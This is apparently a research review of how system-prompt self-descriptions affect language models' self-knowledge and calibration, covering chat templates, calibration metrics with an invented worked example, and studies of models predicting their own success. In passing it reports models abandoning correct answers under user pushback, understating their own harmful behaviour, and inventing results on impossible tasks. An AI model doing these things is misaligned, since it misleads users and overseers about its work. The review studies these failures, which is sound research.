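# How describing a language model in its system prompt affects its self-knowledge and calibration

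## System prompts, self-knowledge and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment in a text is, and continues the text accordingly. A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to tell the model what it is and how to behave. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one that the company puts at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps, both to supply current information, such as the list of Anthropic's models, and to encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) can write their own system prompt or leave it out.

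Many system prompts describe the model. They may call it an AI, give it a name, present it as an agent with an identity, or cast it as a human expert. Companies do this for reasons such as branding and tone, but the wording may also affect how the model answers questions about what it can do. Experiments are needed to determine whether the wording changes what the model knows about its abilities and limits or only what it says about them. The answer matters in practice because an agent needs to know when not to act if failure would have serious consequences, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

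Self-knowledge here means accurate information a model has about its own abilities, limits or behaviour, as tested against what it does. A self-report is any statement a model generates about itself, accurate or not. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its observed success rate. No established research group appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would vary the description of the model's identity, keep the tasks the same, and score the model's predictions of its own success. The evidence comes from experiments that each test part of the question.

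### Base models, instruct models and chat templates

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which yields a base model that only continues whatever text it receives. Further training on conversations and instructions turns it into an instruct model, which answers as an assistant. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many openly available models, stresses that the instruct model is still continuing a single sequence of text. Software follows a rule called a chat template to join the list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), into one string with hidden markers that show where each message begins and who is speaking.

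Templates differ between models, and even two models built from the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers. A model performs much worse with the wrong markers. Most templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

A system prompt is therefore earlier text in the same sequence, with no separate channel into the model. It influences the reply because training has taught the model to treat text in that position as instructions. To isolate the effect of a description, researchers have to keep the template fixed, since the format alone can affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that the format added about 2.7 percentage points of calibration error on top of the harm from instruction tuning.

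### Sample descriptions

Experiments on self-description use a handful of recurring framings. The table gives a short sample of each.

| Framing | Sample system prompt |
|---|---|
| No description | (empty) |
| AI assistant | "You are an AI assistant designed to be helpful, harmless, and honest" |
| Named model | "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." |
| Agent with an identity | "You are Maren, an autonomous agent with a lasting identity and goals of your own." |
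| Human expert | "You are a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at leading hospitals." |

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025), an audit of sixteen openly available models, uses the empty prompt and the AI-assistant sentence as its two neutral conditions. The neurosurgeon line paraphrases one of its four professional personas, which are roles assigned by a prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) cites the ChatGPT sentence as the widely reported opening of that product's system prompt, and uses similar one-line statements, some true and some false, as its experimental treatment. The agent prompt is invented for illustration. A forum post, *models differ in identity propensities*, describes a related set-up in which a system prompt gives the model an identity and the experimenter then asks the model to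 rate possible changes to that identity.

Instruct models learn a self-description in training, so they still have one when the system prompt is empty. The models acknowledged being AIs in nearly every answer under both of Diep's neutral conditions. The sentence "You are an AI assistant" may therefore add little to what an instruct model would say anyway, while the neurosurgeon prompt contradicts the self-description the model learned.

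Real prompts also combine several elements. Diep tested one wording per persona, so the profession changes together with the biography. The neurosurgeon is renowned and has 25 years of practice, while the financial advisor has hundreds of clients. A difference between their results cannot be attributed to the profession alone. Commercial prompts combine even more elements. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) names the model near the top, then covers products, refusals, medical questions and writing style at length.

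### Four kinds of self-knowledge

The simplest kind of self-knowledge is knowing what one is: whether one is a language model, which one, who made it, and whether one has a body. Models can lack this knowledge. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o (made by OpenAI) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (made by Google) which version of Claude they were, and both readily answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model that reliably knew its own name would have rejected the premise. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 14,381 test items, tests this knowledge indirectly. In one item, the model must judge whether replying to messages thoughtfully or relying on charm and beauty is the more viable way for it to persuade someone.

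A model may also know the limits of its knowledge. Li and colleagues have a model answer a difficult question and then say, yes or no, whether it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which the yes or no matches whether the answer was correct. This measure has a weakness that also comes up with calibration. A model that gets 10% of the questions right and always says no would score 90% without being able to tell which questions it can solve.

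How a model's self-knowledge arises is a separate question from whether it is accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a case study in which the mechanism for recognising whether a person or thing is familiar seems to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If this holds more widely, a prompt could in principle change a model's judgement of what it knows without changing the knowledge itself.

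A third kind of estimate is a model's chance of succeeding at a task. Barkan and colleagues asked models for the probability that they would solve a programming task, and separately had them attempt it. The researchers distinguish confidence before an attempt from confidence afterward, when the model can assess its answer. Knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee success, since a model may have been trained on everything written about a programming library and still write code that fails its tests.

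Finally, self-knowledge includes a model's knowledge of its own behavioural tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured, among other things, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, and compared that rate with the model's own prediction. An accurate prediction may be unflattering. Earlier work gave some reason to expect accuracy. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) briefly reviews experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of it, and others in which models that had learned to write insecure code could say that they did so.

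Published taxonomies draw these categories differently. Li and colleagues put confidence in one's answers under metacognition and the limits of one's knowledge under self-awareness. They also include the stability of a self-image, which they test by asking a model the same question ten times, such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is, and scoring how often the answer repeats. A model that always answers "vanilla" would get full marks. Since there is no fact for the answer to match, the test measures the consistency of a self-report and falls outside self-knowledge as defined above.

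### Three ways a prompt could act

A system prompt can supply true information. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 gives the model's name and says that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. It adds that the model can know of these events only from this notice. Such information should make answers about the topics it covers more accurate if it is true and less accurate if it is false, but it should not change success on unrelated tasks.

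To help a model predict its own success, a system prompt has to include information relevant to the tasks. A model's name gives it little information about which programming problems it will fail, and most of its training text predates any published test of it. A developer might instead add "You solve about 60% of the tasks in this set", which would let the model correct its average confidence but would not help it identify the tasks it will fail. "You usually fail tasks that involve dates and time zones", if true, could help it do both.

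A prompt can instead change the tone or character of the report. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, the system message asks for a chatbot that talks like a pirate. When a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model correctly answers, in pirate dialect, that a human can eat none. A prompt can change a model's reports about itself more than this, because a listener often has nothing to check them against. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the model denied being conscious in 92.0% of cases when the prompt had already stated that it has no inner life. The paper interprets this as compliance with the prompt, and a denial rate obtained this way is weak evidence about the model's nature.

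If a description works through tone, it should change the model's stated confidence but not its success rate. A humble character would lower stated confidence and a celebrated surgeon might raise it, often by a similar amount on every task, so the model would be no better at distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. Calibration could still improve, because most models that Barkan and colleagues and others have tested are overconfident. Almost any wording that makes such a model sound more modest will bring its average confidence closer to its actual success rate.

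The remaining possibility is that the prompt changes the performance being predicted. A model that speaks as a layperson may reason less carefully, or give a shorter answer, and get more tasks wrong. Its calibration would then get worse even if its stated confidence stayed the same. An experimenter who measures success once, under a neutral prompt, and then collects confidence under several personas would miss this. To detect it, they would need to run the tasks again under every prompt and, ideally, score each set of predictions against each set of results.

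These effects can occur together, and a neurosurgeon prompt could plausibly change both what the model reports about itself and how well it does the work. Even if the model really does get better at telling its successes from its failures, it may be using a general idea of what AI systems find hard rather than knowledge of itself. This is why Blandfort and Pawar also asked each question about "capable AI agents in general".

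### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

All the standard measures of calibration need two inputs for each attempt, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a record of whether the attempt succeeded. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three ways researchers obtain the confidence: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, asking the model to state a figure, and inferring confidence from behaviour such as hedging and refusal. The three can disagree within one model. Stated confidence matters most in practice because users normally see only the model's words, but a change of wording can also affect it most easily. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude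 Sonnet 4.6.

Write *pᵢ* for the model's confidence on attempt *i*, and *yᵢ* for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, over *N* attempts. A model has perfect calibration if, among all the attempts to which it gives confidence *p*, a fraction *p* succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts the attempts into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bin:

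$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *Bₘ* is the set of attempts in bin *m*, acc is the success rate in that bin, and conf is the average confidence. The value depends on where the analyst draws the bins. It also doesn't show direction, so 0.10 may mean too much confidence or too little.

Signed bias restores the direction. It is the average confidence minus the success rate:

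$$\mathrm{Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)$$

A positive value means overconfidence when the prediction concerns success, and Barkan and colleagues use this difference as their measure of overconfidence. Blandfort and Pawar apply the same formula to behaviour, with measured rates in place of single outcomes. There, a negative bias on a harmful behaviour means that the model understates how often it behaves that way. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias, so it can be zero when ECE is not.

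The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a model that says 50% every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. If the attempts fall into groups *k* that each share one confidence value *pₖ*, with *nₖ* attempts and success rate *ȳₖ*, and *ȳ* is the overall success rate, then

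$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The first sum measures calibration, penalizing stated probabilities that differ from the actual success rates. The sum with the minus sign is resolution, which rewards sorting attempts into groups that succeed at different rates. The last term depends only on the model's overall success rate.

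Signals with similar ECE can differ greatly in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, a signal read from inside the model, and agreement among repeated answers. Their ECE values were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, differences well within what chance could produce, yet agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The exact ratio is uncertain because these pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.

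Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. With *n₊* successes and *n₋* failures,

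$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The half credit for ties is a common convention, but not every paper follows it. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives ties nothing, which can lower the result considerably when a model states the same few figures again and again. For predicted rates, as opposed to single successes and failures, Blandfort and Pawar use the correlation between predicted and measured rates to similar effect.

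Researchers disagree about how much weight AUROC deserves. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its ranking is informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in deployment, where people have to act on the stated number. Their view makes sense for a user deciding whether to trust an answer marked 90%. Ranking is the better test of whether a prompt has given a model any knowledge of which tasks it will fail, though it also needs a check on performance.

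### A worked example

In this invented example, a model attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. It states 80% confidence on every easy task and succeeds on 40 of them. It states 60% confidence on every hard task and succeeds on 20.

The model's average confidence on the easy tasks is 80%, which matches its success rate. On the hard tasks, its average confidence is 60% but it succeeds 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20. Each group contains half the tasks, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Overall, the model's average confidence is 70% and its success rate is 60%, so its signed bias is +0.10. Its Brier score is 0.16 on the easy tasks and 0.28 on the hard ones, which averages to 0.22. The overall score equals the calibration term (0.02) minus the resolution term (0.04) plus the uncertainty term (0.24).

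For AUROC, the 60 successes and 40 failures make 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 1,200 pairs (40 easy successes against 30 hard failures), the lower in 200, and the same in 1,000. Counting each tie as half gives 1,700 / 2,400, or about 0.71. Counting ties as zero would give 0.50, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know how each one counted ties.

Now suppose that a new system prompt changes something. The table shows five possibilities beside the original.

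| Invented case | ECE | Signed bias | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 80% on easy tasks, 60% on hard | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Every confidence 10 points higher | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Every confidence 10 points lower | 0.10 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on easy tasks; on hard tasks, 75% where it succeeds and 50% where it fails | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
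| Original confidences, but only 10 hard tasks succeed | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Raising or lowering every confidence figure by the same amount does not change the order of the tasks, so AUROC stays at 0.71 and resolution at 0.04. The model is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The 10-point cut brings the signed bias to zero but leaves ECE unchanged, because the model is now 10 points too low on easy tasks and 10 points too high on hard ones. A prompt can therefore change calibration without adding self-knowledge. In practice, shifts are rarely this even. Confidence cannot go above 100%, so a large upward shift squeezes high figures together and creates ties, which can change AUROC somewhat.

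In the row with 60% on every task, the model's confidence is constant and equal to its overall accuracy, which is the case *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about. ECE is perfect, but the confidence statements are useless for choosing between tasks. In the next row, the model has gained some ability to pick out the hard tasks it will solve, so the Brier score and AUROC both improve, but ECE doubles because the stated confidences are far from the actual success rates. An experimenter who reported only ECE would conclude that this prompt had done harm.

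In the last row, the model's stated confidence on each task is unchanged. AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.80 only because the prompt made the model worse at hard tasks, for which its confidence was already lower. Better discrimination under a new persona is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if success on the tasks has stayed about the same.

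## How well models predict their own success without a self-description

Researchers need to know how well a model predicts its own success without a description before they can tell whether one improves its self-knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automated tests show whether an attempt worked. The models in these experiments are nearly always overconfident, and most are only somewhat better than chance at distinguishing tasks they will solve from those they will fail. This line of work goes back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who asked whether language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

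### Predictions before an attempt

Barkan and colleagues first tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The models estimated their chance of solving each task in a single attempt, separately from the attempt itself. The researchers gave reasoning models no reasoning allowance, because these models could otherwise have solved a task in their hidden reasoning before predicting the result.

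The system prompt for the prediction doesn't describe the model. It includes an instruction not to solve the problem yet and a warning that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. Despite the warning, every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but there was no such trend among the Llama and GPT models.

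Most models distinguished their successes from their failures better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, although Claude scores rose with general capability and Llama and GPT scores did not.

Later work finds the same overconfidence in newer models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their success on command-line tasks such as repairing a code repository or configuring a service. The models were GLM-5.2, a leading openly available model, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small models that can run on a consumer device. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by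 less than their success rates fell. The study didn't include the leading commercial systems, so it can't show whether those are still as overconfident as their predecessors.

On a token authentication task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both may have been judging how hard the task looked without accounting for their own ability. On another task, the estimates did reflect the difference in ability. Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

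### When failure has a price

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. The model earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code. It stated its likelihood of success before accepting or declining the contract. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with any code the model had submitted and the result, so it could learn from its record. It got no feedback on contracts it declined.

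The system prompt here does describe the model, but in little detail. It opens with "You are an LLM being utilized as a software development contractor." It also instructs the model to treat failing a contract it accepted as a sign of overconfidence, and to be more judicious afterwards. Any change over the nine contracts therefore reflects this instruction as well as the failures themselves.

To build the contracts, the researchers took 271 tasks that every model tested at that point had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They used these to fill all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted every outcome correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. The design has a drawback for studying self-knowledge, because the models all succeed or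 all fail on a given task, so a model could do well by recognising what is hard for language models in general.

Every model's average prediction was still above 50% at the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its expected profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

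The models that earned more had not become much better at telling good contracts from bad ones. AUROC did not improve for Sonnet 3.5, and it got worse for several smaller models. A model that accepts nearly every contract makes no use of its own ranking, so it can earn more by declining the contracts it rates lowest, even if the ranking hasn't improved. Developers can therefore improve a model's decisions with a prompt that only makes it more cautious, which means better decisions under a new prompt aren't evidence of better self-knowledge.

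Barkan and colleagues used the same decisions to check whether stated confidence has anything to do with behaviour. For each level of accumulated profit *w*, they looked for the threshold *p*ₜ(*w*) that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and most decisions fell on the side that the threshold predicted. A rational agent whose estimate lies exactly at the threshold is indifferent between the two choices, which gives an equation for the value *u* that it places on money:

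$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

The scale of *u* is arbitrary, so we can set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. If a model with no profit so far accepted only when its estimated likelihood was above 70% (an invented figure), then *u*(−1) would be −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, and losing a dollar would weigh more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. However, the models had to write their likelihood immediately before their decision, so the decision may have followed from the number they had just written.

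### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent, a model that works through a task by running commands and reading the results, estimates its chance of success more accurately as it progresses. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in software projects. Ten OpenAI and Claude models, some with reasoning switched on, could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after every call.

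All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through the tasks, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting than at the first step. The Sonnet models improved at this early on, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but they lost the gain as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail. Several of them recovered when asked to reflect on the finished answer. Reasoning models did no better than the others at avoiding overconfidence or at telling success from failure.

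This experiment used the fullest self-description of the three. The prompt begins "You are an AI agent being utilized for software engineering tasks" and adds that the model must be well calibrated about its abilities, including its strengths and weaknesses. According to the prompt, accurate estimates matter more than success. The models were still overconfident. Barkan and colleagues did not repeat the tasks without this wording, so its effect is unknown.

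In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used one agent to attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes to the code, and a second agent running on the same model to estimate the chance of success on each. When estimating before the attempt, the second agent could read the task and the code but could not run anything. When estimating afterwards, it saw the proposed change. In another condition, its prompt included an instruction to look for faults before giving an estimate. The prompt excerpts in the paper specify what the agent should examine but don't describe the agent itself.

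| Model and success rate | Before the attempt | After it, ordinary review | After it, looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | +0.35; AUROC 0.62 | +0.39; AUROC 0.58 | +0.26; AUROC 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | +0.77; AUROC 0.53 | +0.55; AUROC 0.51 | +0.40; AUROC 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | +0.37; AUROC 0.64 | +0.34; AUROC 0.55 | +0.20; AUROC 0.64 |

The signed figures measure overconfidence. The paper's main example is Gemini 3 Pro, which predicted 77% success after attempting the tasks but had succeeded on 22% of them. Its estimates before the attempt were even less accurate, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks by likelihood of success.

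All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the proposed code, it estimated 82%, but the code failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

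As the work progressed, GPT-5.2-Codex became better calibrated but no better at telling successful attempts from failures. Its ECE fell from 0.32 a quarter of the way through to 0.19 at three quarters, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Its average estimate dropped from 67% to 47%, on successful and failed attempts alike. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, which made it underconfident, and it dropped slightly more on the attempts that would succeed. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent that read the work in progress.

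An agent's confidence may also have a high AUROC mostly because it reflects which task the agent was given or how many steps it has taken, rather than how well the attempt is going. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B stated its confidence at each step of simulated household chores. Before any calibration training, its AUROC was about 0.78 across all tasks and steps combined, but only 0.65 when comparing attempts at the same task. A rule based only on the number of steps taken reached 0.75.

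### Asking for faults

Asking the models to look for faults reduced overconfidence in all three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, by up to 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary review. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, a one-line fix to a library catalogue failed after the ordinary review had called it plausible and given it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding review identified a later function that would still drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

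To check whether such cases were typical, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell on successful and failed attempts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures, so the prompt made the model more pessimistic without making it better at telling successes from failures. A standard statistical correction fitted to the outcomes of the ordinary reviews lowered ECE much further, to 0.01. For the other two models, estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.5. A real gain in discrimination would produce this pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant.

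Even the improved estimates are poor forecasts. Predicting GPT-5.2-Codex's overall success rate of 35% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.23. The fault-finding review scored worse, at 0.31, and cost more than twice as much per task as the ordinary one. Still, the changed wording moved average confidence by 13 to 15 points, even though it didn't describe the model. An experiment on identity descriptions needs to show an effect beyond what an instruction to be critical can produce.

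### Knowing whether one knows, and what one will answer

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, the number may reflect how people write about confidence more than anything the model can detect in itself. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore doesn't ask for a percentage and instead uses a method from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are but can decline a difficult trial.

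In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record on similar questions is in the prompt, and the aim is to get as many right answers as possible between them. Ackerman had already tested each model on every question, and could check whether it passed those it had got wrong to the teammate. The analysis controlled for surface features such as topic, length and, for the science questions, difficulty as rated by people. Many models, especially recent ones, still showed some sign of knowing what they knew, but the link was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when the analysis replaced correctness with a closer proxy for the model's confidence, the spread of the probabilities it had given to the possible answers.

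The models also relied on cues that had little to do with their own ability. Several were more likely to pass on questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. A question's surface features and the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer often predicted its decision as well as its earlier performance did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above the better teammate's, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

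The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt shows a question the model has answered before, leaves out the earlier answer, says that it was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Some answers change whenever the wording changes, so in a control condition the prompt says that the earlier response was lost in transmission. If *c* is the share of answers that change, the score is

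$$\text{lift}=\frac{c_{\text{wrong}}-c_{\text{lost}}}{1-c_{\text{lost}}}$$

A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Some of these changes could come from other strategies, such as guessing, picking an unlikely option or answering more randomly. Further tests ruled these out on both question sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. None of these three was the best at delegating, so the two abilities seem to be separate. Models were more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it, whereas a person who could foresee their own answer would find it easiest to avoid when they were sure.

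The prompt's wording affected the score here too. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same two games, compared the prompt "Choose again" with a firmer one that told the model to choose a different answer. The firmer prompt raised the rate of changed answers by 3.0 points on one question set and 4.4 on the other.

### Limits that models set for themselves

A model with stable self-knowledge should also judge its own limits consistently. A model that calls a task possible and later calls it impossible was wrong one of those times, though consistent judgements can also be wrong. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write tasks they could do and tasks they could not, with reasons such as missing context, lack of expertise or ethical objections. Each model then got back 400 tasks of each kind and, for each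 task, either attempted it or declared it infeasible and gave a reason.

The two judgements agreed on 70% to 80% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. They counted as agreeing only if both the answer and the reason matched, so some of the disagreements are only about why a task is impossible. The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that models are unsure of their capabilities more than 80% of the time.

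On tasks at the limit of their skill or computing power, models more often rejected tasks they had earlier written as feasible. On tasks with missing context, most did the reverse and answered questions they had designed to be unanswerable. The study counted any conclusive answer as a judgement that the task was feasible, even if the answer was wrong. Writing a task of the right difficulty is also a separate skill. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed, as a feasible task, writing a 200-word story with rules for every third, fourth, fifth and seventh word and no word used twice.

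In *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), Kale altered tasks that models had written and confirmed as feasible, by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and shifting the numbers by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then called 46% of the altered tasks infeasible, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 called 79% infeasible. Kale concludes that the models had drawn their confidence from memorised problems. This is possible, but only the altered tasks went through the final prompt. *Line of Duty* found that models also reverse their judgments on unaltered tasks, so some of these reversals may have happened without the changes. Experts checked that the altered tasks were still feasible, but making several changes at once could have made some of them confusing.

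A model can recognise a limit and still not act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 command-line tasks that no agent could complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84%), but there were only 26 (41%) in which it also abandoned the task as instructed, gave the right reason and did not invent a result. These tasks test whether a model can tell that something is impossible for any agent, which is easier to establish than what it cannot do itself.

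Chen and colleagues then let an automated search rewrite the prompts and the software around the model, leaving the model unchanged. Correct handling of impossible tasks rose from 45% to 94% on the tasks used for the search. A similar search on customer-service tasks did not improve results on new tasks, where the score on impossible tasks stayed at 25% and the share of feasible tasks that the agent solved fell from 59% to 28%.

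## What the chat format does to self-description and confidence

An instruct model gets information about its role even when the system prompt is empty, because the chat template marks which words are the assistant's own. The condition that experimenters call "no description" therefore still presents the model as an assistant. Some experiments measure the template's effect by removing it and comparing how the model describes itself with and without it. Others keep the template but move the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, then ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct.

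### How models register their own turn

A model has to register whose turn a text is in before that can affect its answers, and many models do so only weakly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed each of 150 texts in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, so that only the markers around it differed. (This is a different team from the one behind AwarenessBench.) The text in the assistant's turn did not have to be something the model had written. The researchers then compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. They describe the activations *h* for a text in role *r* roughly as

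$$h^{(r)}\approx c+\mathbf 1[r=\text{assistant}]\,u+\varepsilon$$

Here *c* reflects the content, *u* is an offset that appears only when the text is in the assistant's turn, and *ε* is everything else. If *u* is large compared with *ε*, the user and system versions of a text lie close together and the assistant version lies farther from both.

Thirteen of the 25 openly available models had such an offset, and seven of the thirteen could also recognise their own messages. No model without the offset could. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if the text was in its own turn and at most 0.07 otherwise. Model size was a poor predictor of the offset, since two models with 9 billion parameters had it at every layer and five with 27 to 36 billion had none.

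To test whether recognition depends on the offset, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models. They replaced the activations along eight directions in each layer with the values from the user version of the same text. The models then almost never claimed the message as their own, but they still got at least 93% of answers right when asked to multiply two numbers or repeat the last number in the message. The study did not measure confidence.

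### Disclaimers with and without the template

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The base models received prompts as plain text, and the instruct models received the same prompts both as plain text and inside their chat template. Comparing base and instruct models on plain text shows the effect of training, and comparing the instruct models with and without the template shows the effect of the template.

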